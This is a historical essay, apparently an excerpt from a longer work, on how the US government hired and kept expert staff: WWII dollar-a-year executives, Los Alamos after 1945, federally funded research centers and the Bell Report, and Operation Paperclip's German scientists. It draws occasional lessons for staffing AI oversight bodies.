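Nelson answered the committee in person on January 28. He told the senators they were hampering him by frightening away businessmen the war effort badly needed, according to a press caption in the Harry S. Truman Library & Museum's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942). He said he needed dollar-a-year men because they knew business, and that he could not get them at government salaries.

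The two arguments are compatible, since Nelson was talking about whom he could hire and Truman about how those people would make decisions once they arrived. Nelson's claim was hard to test while the arrangement existed, because no executive had a reason to accept $8,000 if his company would go on paying him $30,000. In March the Civil Service Commission made hiring for the war agencies much quicker, but this did not narrow the pay gap.

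### The rules Nelson adopted

Nelson kept his dollar-a-year men but put conditions on their appointment. None was to hold a post in which he made decisions directly affecting his own company. The board was to appoint a man for a dollar a year only if it could not find someone equally qualified who would take a government salary.

He also left the power to sign contracts with the Army and Navy. Some people had urged him to set up a separate buying organization, but he told the Truman Committee that he had rejected the idea at once. He explained that the men he wanted could not have held that power without exposing themselves to "great criticism". He also thought that transferring it would slow war production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month.

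This was probably the most useful of the safeguards, because it kept executives from awarding contracts to their own employers. But the WPB still decided who got scarce materials. Every three months its Requirements Committee added up the requests for each commodity, cut them to fit the supply and divided up what was available. The board also decided how quickly factories that made consumer goods had to convert to war work.

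An executive on leave from a washing-machine company might advise the board on whether manufacturers may keep using steel until June. He signs no contract and makes no decision about his own company alone, yet every month of delay is worth money to it. A rule that bars officials from decisions about their own company works well when the government is choosing among suppliers, but badly when it is deciding how strictly to treat a whole industry. Regulators have to make that second kind of decision, which is why company ties would matter for AI experts who judge AI developers.

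### Did the executives hold back the war effort?

Robert Guthrie, chief of the WPB's textile, clothing and equipage division, charged that the board's dollar-a-year men were generally slowing the war effort. He resigned within Nelson's first 60 days, TIME reported. The Truman Committee devoted a report to his charges, *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942), which dealt with the conversion of factories to war work, particularly in consumer industries.

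By June 1942 the committee had concluded that the executives could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries", and it suggested that their loyalties had delayed war production. This charge was milder than corruption but harder to prove. A bribe may leave a record, but an executive who honestly believes that his industry needs three more months to convert may be biased or may know something about machine tools that his critics do not.

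The witnesses also had positions to defend. Guthrie had resigned over the issue, Truman had distrusted big business before the WPB existed, and Nelson was protecting his staff. Production figures cannot settle the matter either. At constant unit costs, American munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943. The dollar-a-year men clearly did not prevent this expansion, but output might have grown faster or more slowly without them.

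The large share of work that went to big companies does not prove bias either. The historian Alonzo Hamby, quoted by the Senate Historical Office, thought it was never feasible to bring tens of thousands of small firms efficiently into the war effort. A better test would compare how soon similar industries converted under WPB officials from the industry and under salaried outsiders. It would have to allow for how hard each industry was to convert.

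Britain had the same trouble. TIME's *U.S. At War* quoted the London Economist, which thought it only human for a British businessman in a government post, whose whole life "has been and will be in the trade," to hesitate to impose painful measures on it. Truman's remedy of ending the outside salary would have brought back the pay gap and removed only one source of divided loyalty. The words "will be" point to another, the man's future career. An executive who resigned from his company and lived on a government salary would still have had a reason to be gentle with his industry if he hoped to return to it after the war.

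### Korea and the later law

Truman's administration revived the practice after the Korean War began in June 1950. TIME noted that Truman had once damned such businessmen and was now glad to get them. Wilson, Nelson's former deputy, was in charge of mobilization and was calling scores of executives to Washington. One was Fred Searls Jr., president of Newmont Mining, who was to advise him on where and how the country could get more raw materials. Searls had worked for the WPB and knew the subject about as well as anyone, and his company sold raw materials.

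The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave the practice a clear legal basis. It let the President appoint people of outstanding experience without pay and exempt them from several conflict-of-interest laws. One of these laws, passed in 1917, barred officials from accepting a salary for their government work from anyone but the government.

Congress tightened the terms in 1955, the year a House subcommittee under Emanuel Celler of New York began investigating the unpaid executives. An agency now had to certify that it could not find a qualified person for a full-time salaried post. It also had to publish each appointee's name and private employer, and the appointee had to list his directorships and financial interests for publication. He could keep his company salary, but he lost his exemption from the conflict-of-interest laws if he negotiated a contract with his employer or acted on its application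 for government help.

In 1962 Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest laws for the whole executive branch and kept much the same distinction. A person who serves the government without pay may still draw a salary from a company. But he commits a crime if he takes a substantial part in a particular matter in which that company has a financial interest, unless the agency grants a waiver or an exemption applies. The rule deals with divided loyalty by keeping him out of the decision, but an agency that hired him to help judge his own industry may lose his advice on the cases he knows best.

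## Why did scientists leave in 1945, and how did government keep access to them?

Most scientists left because the war was over and they had careers to return to. Los Alamos shrank from a wartime peak of 3,000 staff to about 1,000, according to Atomic Archive. All eight men who led its technical divisions at the end of the war, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, had left by February 8, 1946.

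Atomic Archive dates the low point in Los Alamos's staffing to about October 1945, which is probably too early. Seven of the eight division leaders left in late December or afterward, and about 90 soldiers were still working in the machine shops in January. The Manhattan District's history of the laboratory says the 150 people who worked on the 1946 bomb tests were roughly an eighth of the staff, which implies a total of about 1,200.

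Some of the shrinkage was deliberate. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos in October 1945, expected the staff to fall to about a third of its wartime level. He would have to replace soldiers living in barracks with civilians who had families, and there were not enough houses for them. He also ordered the machine shops to cut their staff by about a third.

Time reported in 1946 that OSRD had quietly gone out of business after employing, in one way or another, almost every able-bodied scientist in the country. Its scientists' departures are weak evidence of their motives because they could not have stayed. Staff at Los Alamos, which remained open, could choose whether to leave.

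### Why people left Los Alamos

Different groups had different reasons to leave:

| Group | Situation in late 1945 |
|---|---|
| Professors on leave | Universities and companies competed for them |
| Young PhDs | They could choose among universities, industry and government laboratories |
| Graduate students | They had unfinished degrees and, often, new families to support |
| Technicians and office staff | Many had old jobs to return to, and the junior ones had poor housing |
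| Soldiers | Most wanted to get out of uniform and go home |

The war ended just as the academic year began, so most professors could not go straight back to teaching. Universities were rebuilding departments that the war had emptied, and physicists had gained a great reputation. The salaries on offer tempted many people to look for other jobs. Rosen, a staff member, recalled in a 1983 interview with Los Alamos National Laboratory that many of them had other offers.

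The typical physicist who chose a university over a government laboratory probably gave up income, although some from Los Alamos surely got better offers than most. In Shapiro and Wood's 1948 survey, physicists earned far less at colleges than in government. Those who returned to the universities presumably valued their students and their freedom to choose a research subject more than the extra pay.

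Students had a similar reason to leave. In September 1945 the laboratory began offering courses during working hours to help its younger staff return to their studies. About 680 men attended and 134 earned college credit. The laboratory's historians complained that the classes got in the way of the work.

Mission did matter to some people. The Los Alamos laboratory's historians wrote that junior technicians in poor housing were anxious to go home "with the removal of patriotic pressure". Their living conditions were no worse than before, but the war no longer gave them a reason to put up with them. Technical work there also nearly stopped in the first months after victory.

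The laboratory's purpose had become a reason for some scientists to leave. A group led by one of the laboratory's most senior members wanted to abandon the site and keep it as a monument. Others wanted to do only peaceful research there. Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy, so nobody could promise what the laboratory would be doing in two years.

Military control added to the discontent, mainly because the Army ran the town. In February 1946 the water lines froze for weeks, and trucks hauled water up from the Rio Grande for residents to collect in buckets. The shortage may have led people who were already unhappy to leave sooner, but it cannot explain why the division leaders left, since nearly all of them had gone by then.

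Within a few months, the value of the mission fell, outside options improved and the job itself became less attractive. Under the decision rule, each of these changes made leaving more likely. If mission had been keeping people at Los Alamos, we would expect many to leave at this point. But many of them would probably have left anyway, because they had only interrupted careers elsewhere.

### How Bradbury held on to the rest

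About 1,600 enlisted scientists and technicians were due for discharge. Los Alamos offered the most capable of them civilian jobs and asked the Army to release them early if they agreed to stay for at least six months. Many accepted. The machine shops had employed up to 120 soldiers, and about 30 returned as civilians. The housing shortage kept the shops from hiring more machinists, so some who wanted to stay may not have been able to.

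Bradbury wrote to General Groves several times in 1946 about the loss of technical staff, according to Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues*. The laboratory had been paying people's way home whenever they chose to leave, so they could wait for a better offer without losing the fare. In May, Bradbury announced that the payments would end on September 1. Undecided people quickly made up their minds, and the staff stabilized. A fare home was small compared with a year's salary, so the new rule probably affected when people left more than whether they left.

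Some scientists stayed despite higher offers elsewhere. The laboratory's historians credit their interest in the work, their belief that the nation needed it, their loyalty to the laboratory and the beauty of the surrounding country. Only the belief that the nation needed the work is mission in the strict sense. The account is probably biased, because its co-author Ralph Carlisle Smith was a division leader who had stayed.

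### The Loomis report and the end of wage controls

Salaries had caused trouble at Los Alamos throughout the war, but wage controls had also restrained other employers. After the surrender, the offers scientists received showed that those controls no longer held back the laboratory's competitors, while Los Alamos still had to follow its wartime rules. At first it kept people by waiving the rules case by case, and on February 1, 1946, it obtained approval for a more realistic pay scale. Even then, officials took so long to review each increase that it was out of date by the time it took effect.

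Scientists elsewhere in the Manhattan Project were also complaining about pay and working conditions. The Manhattan District appointed a committee of three academics and two university business officers, led by Professor Loomis of the University of Illinois. One of the business officers, Robert Underhill of the University of California, had helped arrange the Los Alamos contract.

The committee's Loomis report of March 19, 1946, recommended higher salaries and more generous employment policies. The District adopted it on June 18 and treated its rates as the ceiling for later raises. By then, the wartime division leaders at Los Alamos had been gone for more than four months.

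A salary ceiling also suited the laboratories as employers. After the manpower controls ended, they commonly accused one another of poaching staff. The government funded all their work, so when one laboratory outbid another for a physicist, the government paid more for someone who already worked on its projects. District officials wanted uniform salaries to reduce this competition, although these would have overridden the contractors' own policies.

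Poaching is also evidence about motive. A physicist who moved from one atomic laboratory to another kept much the same public purpose, and so did not have to choose between mission and money. Salary, colleagues, equipment or housing must usually have decided the move.

### Paying professors to stay where they were

The government could keep using scientists without keeping them on staff. Los Alamos hired many of its departing senior staff as consultants, who came back periodically to work with the permanent staff. Some of the departing scientists strongly opposed further secret or weapons work, but more were willing to help. In August 1946, 57 outsiders attended a six-day conference at Los Alamos to discuss the laboratory's program.

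Military research contracts reached many more people. *Time* listed Navy contracts worth $600,000 with MIT, $350,000 with the University of Chicago and $280,000 with Caltech. The Navy expected to spend about $45 million on research and the Army about $90 million, with another $40 million from the Manhattan District. Together, these sums were several times the universities' entire prewar research budget.

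In *Public Law 588* (1946), the U.S. Congress created the Office of Naval Research and an advisory committee of outsiders. Members received $50 for each day they attended a meeting, plus travel expenses. The daily fee was more than twice what the median professor with a PhD earned per working day in 1948.

A professor with a Navy contract kept his post and stayed at his own university, as under many of OSRD's contracts. A contract that paid for a new instrument could attract him even if he didn't care about the Navy, so the government no longer needed an emergency to get his help.

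This worried many scientists, who feared, according to Time, that the armed forces were about to take over American science and direct it toward military ends. Where money was concerned, their fear had some basis. By 1962 the federal government was paying for well over half of the research budgets of Harvard, Columbia, MIT, Stanford and several other universities. That figure comes from the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the bureau's director, David Bell.

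Contracts had another limitation. The government could use them to buy research and occasional advice, but it still needed somebody in Washington to decide which research to buy and judge whether it was any good.

### Public Law 313

The government needed employees for that work, and Congress made an exception to the civil service pay scale for a few of them. A hearing on the bill, the U.S. Congress' *Creation of additional positions in professional and scientific service* (1947), took place on July 18, 1947, and Public Law 313 was approved two weeks later.

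The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 758* (1948), which amended the 1947 law, gave 13 posts each to the Army, Navy and Air Force and 6 to the Secretary of Defense, 45 in all. It allowed salaries of $10,000 to $15,000, up from the maximum of $13,000 that Levine gives for the 1947 law. The Civil Service Commission had to approve each rate. The Secretary of Defense had to give Congress each holder's name, salary, qualifications and duties every year, but could report secret cases in closed session.

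The salaries were competitive. Even the lowest was slightly more than the median industrial PhD in his early fifties earned in 1948, though the most sought-after people in industry earned more than the median.

The armed services together got only 45 posts, while the Manhattan Project's contractors alone had employed about 150 people at more than $9,000 a year. The law could help a military laboratory hire a director, but not the division leaders and senior engineers under him. NASA later used posts of this kind too.

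### Laboratories and centers outside the civil service

The atomic laboratories avoided the problem because universities and companies remained the employers, as they had been during the war. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over on January 1, 1947, the University of California continued to run Los Alamos. The University of Chicago ran Argonne, and a new association of universities ran Brookhaven, in New York.

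District officials had worked out the pay rules for the changeover in late 1946. If fewer than half of a contractor's employees at a site were on the government-funded payroll, the contractor's own pay policies applied. If half or more were, officials would look first to the contractor's established policies, unless those conflicted with the Commission's policies for the area. Otherwise, officials would give the most weight to local practice. The government kept some control over salaries without putting the scientists on the government pay scale.

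The armed forces went further and used organizations that existed mainly to serve them. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organization that works almost entirely for government and sets its own salaries. RAND began supplying analysis to the Air Force immediately after the war. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defense for North America. The MITRE Corporation and the Aerospace Corporation helped the Air Force specify complicated systems and guide the companies that built them, which the Air Force called systems engineering and technical direction.

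These centers could assemble a staff faster than an agency could under civil service rules. Most also received a "fee" on top of their costs, although they had no shareholders. The fee helped them through gaps between contracts and paid for research they chose themselves. The Bureau of the Budget accepted their argument that they could not attract and keep highly competent scientists without some independent research. This freedom had little to do with mission, but it helped make the centers better places to work.

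### What Aerospace paid

Pay at these centers soon became a political issue. By 1962, congressional committees and others had proposed controls on salaries at private organizations that worked only for the government. They wanted to prevent waste and stop the centers from luring away federal staff.

Aerospace became a particular target. In May 1965, a House Armed Services subcommittee held four days of hearings on the company's finances and management, recorded in *Aerospace Corporation, study of fiscal and management policy and control* (1965). The full committee published the subcommittee's report that August.

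A later round of the same dispute produced exact figures. Congress's auditors, in GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers*, compared the company's pay with the top of the federal executive scale, the salary of a cabinet secretary:

| September 1994 | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Federal executive salary, Level I | $148,400 |
| Aerospace corporate officers, average salary | $176,000 |
| Aerospace corporate officers, average total compensation | $240,000 |

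The average Aerospace officer's salary was about 19 percent higher than that of the Secretary of Defense. Sixteen of the company's 32 executives earned more than the Secretary did, according to GAO. No ordinary civil servant would have earned as much as the Secretary, so the gap between an Aerospace officer and the Air Force official who supervised the contract was probably wider still. The figures cover only executives, so they don't show how ordinary Aerospace engineers' pay compared with that of federal engineers.

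Aerospace's total spending on executive salaries had risen 78 percent in three years. Much of this came from a 45 percent increase in the number of executives, so the average executive salary rose by about 23 percent. The company also paid hiring bonuses of $30,000 each in 1993. Pentagon auditors first questioned whether the officers' salaries were reasonable, then dropped that objection and asked for better justification of the officers' fringe benefits. Congress nevertheless limited pay at the Defense Department's centers to the Level I salary from July 1, 1995, which ended much of the centers' freedom to set pay for senior staff.

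### The Bell Report's objection

In July 1961, President Kennedy asked for the review that became the Bell Report. Bell's staff questioned 10 agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and interviewed officials at 28 sites. The Secretary of Defense and the head of NASA were among those who signed the report. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year before World War II to more than $10 billion, and organizations outside the government did about 80 percent of the work.

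The signatories thought this arrangement should continue, but they objected that the government was losing the ability to direct it. They insisted that full-time officials must decide what work to fund, supervise it and judge the results. In recent years, especially at the Defense Department, the government had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do these jobs.

They blamed the pay gap for much of the trouble. Recent raises had gone mainly to the lower federal grades, so many officials who ran large research programs earned substantially less than contractors' employees who worked on small parts of them. For at least ten years, the government had failed to get its share of new PhDs in mathematics and physics, the best engineering graduates, experienced missile specialists and laboratory directors.

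The system worked against the civil service because a sense of purpose can make up for low government pay only if the better-paid job lacks that purpose. Suppose an engineer earns $12,000 a year supervising a missile contract for the Air Force, and a center that advises the Air Force on the same missile offers him $16,000. The mission is almost identical in both jobs, so it gives him no reason to refuse. If he accepts, the government pays $4,000 more for his knowledge and has to replace him with someone less experienced.

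According to the Bell Report, contractors offered scientists better facilities as well as higher salaries. Contractors also often got the more interesting assignments, while government laboratories got routine ones and had to help evaluate the contractors. Scientists who worked for contractors could take their ideas directly to senior officials, which government scientists often could not do. In the Defense Department, military supervisors and the practice of reserving top jobs for officers also put civilians off, much as the prospect of Army control had put off Oppenheimer's recruits in 1943.

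The signatories considered significant and challenging work the most important element of a successful research organization, even though they were pressing Congress to raise salaries. They had an interest in exaggerating the pay problem, because Kennedy's bill to bring federal pay closer to private pay was before Congress. Their admission that they were close to losing control of their own programs deserves more trust than their claims about pay, because heads of agencies seldom volunteer such a thing.

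To address these problems, the signatories wanted to pay federal scientists about what similar private jobs paid, and to reimburse contractors' salaries by the same standard. A senior official would have to approve any contractor's salary above about $25,000. Laboratory directors would get more money and authority of their own. The signatories also suggested a "Government institute", a public body with its own board, career system and pay scale that could offer a center's freedom while staying inside the government.

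### Were the centers worth it?

Defenders of the nonprofits argued that someone with no product to sell had to oversee the entire weapon system. *‘Nonprofits’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force, compares a systems engineer to an architect, who must know something about plumbing, heating and building codes to make the right compromises. It holds that technical management demands "the ultimate in objectivity".

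This is a good argument against giving the job to a missile manufacturer, which could favor its own equipment. The Bell Report also said that a company that advised the government on a weapon should not later supply a major part of it. But the center's independence from its customer, the Air Force, is less convincing. A center without shareholders still has an interest in its own survival, and one that depends on the Air Force has a reason not to say that a program is unnecessary.

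The centers also let the government work around a pay scale that only Congress could change. They gave it access to people it could not otherwise hire, even in peacetime, without the urgency of a war. Bell's group was probably right both to keep the centers and to want stronger officials above them. A center can design a test or analyze a result, but an official who cannot follow its reasoning has to accept its conclusion. The Bell Report listed regulation, which makes up much of AI oversight, among the functions that contractors were likely to perform less successfully than the government.

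The arrangement's weakness was that it made reform less urgent. The Bell Report warned that contracting had become an alternative to correcting the government's own deficiencies. Later attempts to correct them were limited. According to Lloyd's *U.S. to Test New Pay Plan For Scientists*, the Navy began a trial of more flexible pay at two sites in 1980, and its success led to a five-year trial at the National Bureau of Standards. In 2002 the Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Science & Technology Community in Crisis* still discussed recruitment and pay at defense laboratories, and recommended legislation to let them test other forms of governance.

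## What did the United States offer the German scientists of Operation Paperclip?

As American physicists left government laboratories for universities and companies, the armed forces filled some of the gaps with specialists who had recently worked for Nazi Germany. At first the United States gave these men short contracts, a daily allowance and extra food for their families. Within a few years it was offering them permanent jobs and citizenship.

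### From temporary work to immigration

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved the program in July 1945 as Project Overcast. It was limited to 350 specialists, according to NASA's *Power to Explore* (2023). Germany had surrendered but Japan had not, and the official purpose was to "assist in shortening the Japanese war". That wording comes from Linda Hunt's critical history of 1991, which Exploring Real History's *Secret Agenda* (2017) reproduces. Under the original rules, the specialists had to return to Germany as soon as they finished the work, and no known or alleged war criminal could come to the United States.

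Japan surrendered within weeks, but the program continued, even though many Americans protested against employing former enemies in peacetime. In March 1946 it became Project Paperclip, named after the clips that marked the files of the most valued candidates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007).

By then the armed services wanted not only to use the Germans' knowledge, which officials called "exploitation", but also to keep it from the Soviet Union and other countries, which they called "denial". Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations?*, writes that denial became the main aim as tension with the Soviet Union grew. This changed what the government had to offer, because scientists who came to help defeat Japan could go home afterward, but keeping them away from Soviet recruiters required them to stay.

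In the summer of 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Europe that a larger program was under consideration. It would allow up to 1,000 Germans in the United States at one time, let them stay longer, and let their families join them, according to the telegram in the Joint Chiefs' *SWNCC 257 File*. President Truman approved Paperclip in a secret directive that year, but the directive still called the work "interim exploitation", according to The Archive's *Operation Paperclip*.

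Morgan (1946) reported in *U.S., British battle Russians in sinister ‘game’ for scientists* that 130 specialists had arrived by February 1946 and about 140 more were on their way. Hagmann gives a total of 642 arrivals by the end of 1952, including a few who were neither German nor Austrian. For the whole period, the historian Brian Crim, in Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*, puts the number of German and Austrian specialists at about 1,500 by 1962, while another historian, Michael Neufeld, estimates about 900. The National Archives holds some 1,700 personnel files, but some belong to people who never left Europe.

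### The contract

In August 1945 Colonel Holger Toftoy, head of the Army's rocket branch, offered one-year contracts to the engineers who had built the V-2, the ballistic missile Germany fired at London and Antwerp. TheCollector's *Operation Paperclip* reports that 127 accepted and that the United States promised to relocate their families.

Morgan, a newspaper correspondent in Berlin, cited a single report that recruits received their old German salary plus $6 a day while in America, so the figure may not have applied to everyone. Six dollars a day comes to $2,190 a year, slightly more than a new graduate's starting salary in the wartime civil service. Families who stayed in Germany received extra food.

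The recruits had much less freedom than American scientists. They arrived without visas and remained in military custody. The Army sent the rocket engineers to Fort Bliss, Texas, where they could not leave the post without an escort. Hans Ziegler, an electrical engineer, joined the Army Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in 1947. An officer reported regularly on his work and conduct, and investigators checked his private letters.

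Ziegler did not get regular immigration status until May 1949. The Signal Corps sent him with an escort to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and came back as a lawful immigrant. He became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954.

### What they could have done in Germany

Most candidates had poor prospects at home. Roger Adams, the chemist who had recruited Werner Bachmann to work on explosives, was advising the American military government by early 1946. He complained that the military government favored weapons specialists while hundreds of other scientists were unemployed or in detention camps. American rules on removing Nazis from public life required the arrest of senior civil servants and research directors, and Adams said many of those arrested had not been Nazis.

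Research in Germany had almost stopped for lack of equipment, books and materials. The Allies were also about to ban military research and control the rest, so a missile engineer could not expect to practice his profession there.

Scientists whom other governments wanted were better off. According to Morgan, the British, French and Soviet authorities had put leading scientists to work, and the Soviets took particular care to give them extra food and fuel. The Americans had moved about 1,500 scientists west in the summer of 1945, before Soviet troops took over the area. Most came voluntarily, but understood they would have had to come anyway.

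An intelligence report that the CIA (1948) kept in its Paperclip files describes how American forces promised one of them, a vitamin researcher, an institute and an apartment, then held him in a camp for more than a year. He later lived and worked in nine square meters with his wife and two children. He then moved to Potsdam, in the Soviet zone, where he received a complete institute, good housing and whatever supplies he asked for. According to the report, he was not pro-Soviet but felt that at his age it mattered more that he worked than for whom. The agency labeled such reports unevaluated, but this one is unlikely to be American propaganda because it makes the Americans look bad.

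Some people did care whom they worked for. The same files mention Willy Fiedler, an engineer who went into business for himself and did not want to work for the French because he disliked their political aims. Others turned down American invitations out of a sense of mission, because they wanted to help rebuild German research.

An invented example shows how competition could change the offer. Suppose an engineer in Bavaria can find only odd jobs worth $600 a year to him, and moving to America would cost him $400 for each year of service. He therefore needs an offer worth $1,000 a year. The Army offers him $2,200, but he would give up $500 a year to avoid living in custody, so the offer is worth $1,700 to him. He accepts, although he does not care about America's purposes. Then a Soviet recruiter offers him a laboratory and an apartment that he values at $2,000 a year. He now needs $2,400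 to choose America, so he would refuse the Army. If the Army also lets him bring his family and settle permanently, which he values at $1,000 a year, its offer is worth $2,700 and he accepts.

British officials faced the same problem, because Britain did not let German scientists bring their families. In June 1946 London urgently asked its intelligence staff in Germany for evidence about this ban and for the names of scientists who had gone to the Soviets (Intelligence Division, Germany, *Enticement of German Scientists and Technicians by the Russians*, 1946).

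### Hiring people to keep them from others

Under the policy of denial, the United States could have reason to recruit a scientist even if it had no use for his work. An intelligence memorandum in the Paperclip files reported a consensus that German atomic scientists could do little for the American program but might help a foreign one. General Groves, whose wartime project had depended partly on refugee physicists, wrote in November 1946 that he did not want foreign physicists anywhere near atomic work.

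Editha Karl-Kroupa, for example, was a chemist who specialized in radioactive elements. She and her husband arrived in June 1953 and lived in a New York hotel that the program used for people without a government contract. Most government laboratories did not want her or expected delays with her security clearance. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA), the military office that ran Paperclip, wrote to more than 20 companies before Monsanto hired her in January 1954.

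Efforts to deny German scientists to the Soviet Union often failed. The CIA memorandum *German Scientists* (May 1950) called them "almost a complete failure" in the period soon after the war, because American officials had no firm policy and immigration rules got in the way. Even after the government relaxed the rules, its offers were not attractive enough. When a scientist named Schintlmeister came from the Soviet Union to recruit in the American zone, officials could not make him a firm job offer. They considered kidnapping him, but he went back to the Soviet Union.

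Air & Space Forces Magazine, by contrast, says the United States clearly won the race for German expertise. The two judgments are partly about different people, since the magazine mainly covers aircraft and rockets, while the memorandum's examples are atomic scientists. The memorandum concluded that controls on movement would not work unless scientists also had good scientific and economic reasons to stay in the West.

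### Nazi records and forced labor

Truman's order excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi Party or had actively supported Nazi militarism, according to Nuremberg Media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021). Strict enforcement would have excluded many of the people the armed services most wanted, including Wernher von Braun, the technical leader of the V-2 program.

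Hunt charges that JIOA officers rewrote the files in 1948, removing evidence of war crimes and committed Nazism. The agency's director, Navy Captain Bosquet Wev, defended its recruits at the time. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memorandum for the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, quotes his letters. Wev conceded that most of the scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or its affiliates, but argued that circumstances had forced nearly all of them to join. He thought Communism was now the far greater danger and that continued concern about Nazi ties was "beating a dead Nazi horse". He warned that the scientists might end up working for the Soviets if immigration officials kept delaying.

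Wev had a point about party membership, since joining could bring a German scientist grants and promotions. But his argument left out what individuals had done. Investigators had particular doubts about Hubertus Strughold, who had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine. According to an intelligence report of April 1947, his success under Hitler suggested that he fully agreed with Nazism, though colleagues called him indifferent or opposed to it. Wev's office gave Strughold a security certificate in September 1948.

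The most serious questions concerned Mittelwerk, the underground factory that built the V-2. Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp dug the factory and worked in it. About 20,000 people died there and at the camp from execution, starvation and disease. Arthur Rudolph, chief engineer of the earlier V-2 factory, enthusiastically supported using prisoner labor in 1943 and later ran production at Mittelwerk. He went on to manage NASA's Saturn V rocket program and left the United States in 1984.

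Von Braun held an honorary rank in the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the camps. According to NASA's history, he had no direct authority over Mittelwerk but visited it several times and knew how the prisoners lived. In the mid-1960s, answering charges by former prisoners, he said he had never seen a prisoner beaten or killed. He admitted learning in 1944 that many had died, and called conditions at Mittelwerk "repulsive". A Justice Department history, quoted by J. Weekly, later concluded that America had become "in some small measure a safe haven for persecutors as well".

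For some recruits, then, the offer included protection from investigation of their past. A German court had begun to examine Ziegler's record when he left for America, and eventually dropped the case because he was absent. A scientist with more to hide could have valued this protection more than the salary.

### Von Braun's group, from Fort Bliss to Huntsville

Early in 1945, Soviet troops were approaching Peenemünde, the German army's rocket center on the Baltic. Von Braun and his associates agreed they would do best with the Americans, who had suffered least from the war and might be able to afford rocket research. They hid 14 tons of documents in a mine and surrendered to American troops on May 2.

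In June Walter Jessel, a German-Jewish refugee serving as an American intelligence officer, questioned the group. In his report, which Crim quotes, he identified their main motive as "continuance of the work". In his diary he called them unrepentant Nazis who knew their bargaining power. He noted that they expected a war between America and Russia and saw themselves as useful to the West. Yet they toyed with going over to the Soviets if the Americans took too long. Jessel had good reason to dislike these men, but he wrote before they had built careers and reputations in America.

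He also reports that few of them felt able to make their own way in Germany or anywhere else. An individual engineer could have very poor alternatives even though the team had a strong bargaining position, since both the Americans and the Soviets wanted it. This gave von Braun great power over his colleagues.

Von Braun and seven senior colleagues landed in Delaware in September 1945. From Fort Bliss, the group prepared captured V-2s for launch at White Sands, New Mexico, where the first flew in April 1946. In April 1950 the Army moved the group to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama. More than 130 Paperclip specialists worked there, according to *Huntsville's Role in Landing on the Moon*, and they developed the Redstone and Jupiter missiles.

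In Huntsville they could work much as they had at Peenemünde, with research, design and testing in one place, while companies mainly supplied parts and handled mass production. "We more or less continued Peenemünde," one of them, Gerhard Reisig, recalled in 1989. They helped launch the first American satellite in January 1958. In 1960 the group moved to NASA, whose new staff in Huntsville included 100 Germans.

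That is about four-fifths of the 127 who had accepted contracts 15 years earlier, but it is only a rough measure of how many stayed, because other Germans had joined the group in the meantime. Von Braun remained in Huntsville until February 1970. Many of his German colleagues retired or took lesser posts when NASA cut the center's staff in the late 1960s, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Marshall Space Flight Center*.

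### Did the program speed up American research?

Individual cases suggest that it did. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech physicist who came to Fort Monmouth in 1947, later patented a way to isolate components on a single piece of semiconductor, which became important for integrated circuits. But he developed this method in industry, and someone else might have invented it soon afterward.

The closest thing to a measurement is for an earlier group, the Jewish scientists who fled Nazi Germany. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigré chemists' fields after 1933. Émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing, which would exaggerate their effect, so the economists used the pre-1933 fields of dismissed German chemists to predict where émigrés would work in America. They still found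 a substantial increase, which came mainly from new researchers entering these fields rather than established inventors producing more.

These results are hard to apply to Paperclip. Many of its recruits did secret military work that may never have appeared in patents, and the armed forces chose specialists in subjects they already intended to fund. A similar study would also need a reliable list of who came, which historians still lack.

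### Why most of them stayed

The first test is whether the pay was lower, and it was lower than in American industry but higher than in West Germany. When Ziegler went back to Europe in 1952 to recruit for the Signal Corps, a major attraction was a salary well above what candidates could earn in West Germany. But American industry paid more than the Army. Lehovec asked to be released from government work and joined an electronics company that same year. Once recruits could take other jobs in America, the government had to compete for them as it did for American scientists.

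The second test is what other options the scientists had, and many had very few. As late as 1956, the program recruited Gernot Winkler, an Austrian astrophysicist who was working in a distillery. He later directed the US Naval Observatory's time service for 30 years.

The third test is whether they stayed, and Crim reports that 90 percent remained in the United States permanently. At Fort Monmouth, 11 of the first 16 still worked at the laboratory about 20 years later, all in senior positions. Staying is weak evidence that mission motivated them, because by then they had homes, citizenship and careers to lose. Two physicists from the Zeiss optics works, Georg Joos and Gerhard Schwesinger, returned to Germany after a few years.

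Some recruits said they believed in America's cause. Strughold wrote in his application for residence that he wanted to help the United States defend liberty and Western civilization, and in 1952 von Braun published an article called "Why I Chose America". Both men were writing for people whose approval they needed. Elsewhere, von Braun recalled more candidly that the only question for his team had been how "the golden cow could be milked most successfully" to pay for space exploration. His deputy Eberhard Rees later admitted that at Peenemünde they had worked on weapons and talked about space flight only in the evenings.

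An engineer could satisfy a wish to build rockets under either government, so that wish belongs in A, the value of the job's other attractions. It probably mattered most to von Braun and his closest colleagues, whom others also wanted to recruit. Regular pay, food for their families and eventually the right to stay were probably enough for less sought-after specialists.

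## How did ARPA, the President's science advisers and JASON use short and part-time service?

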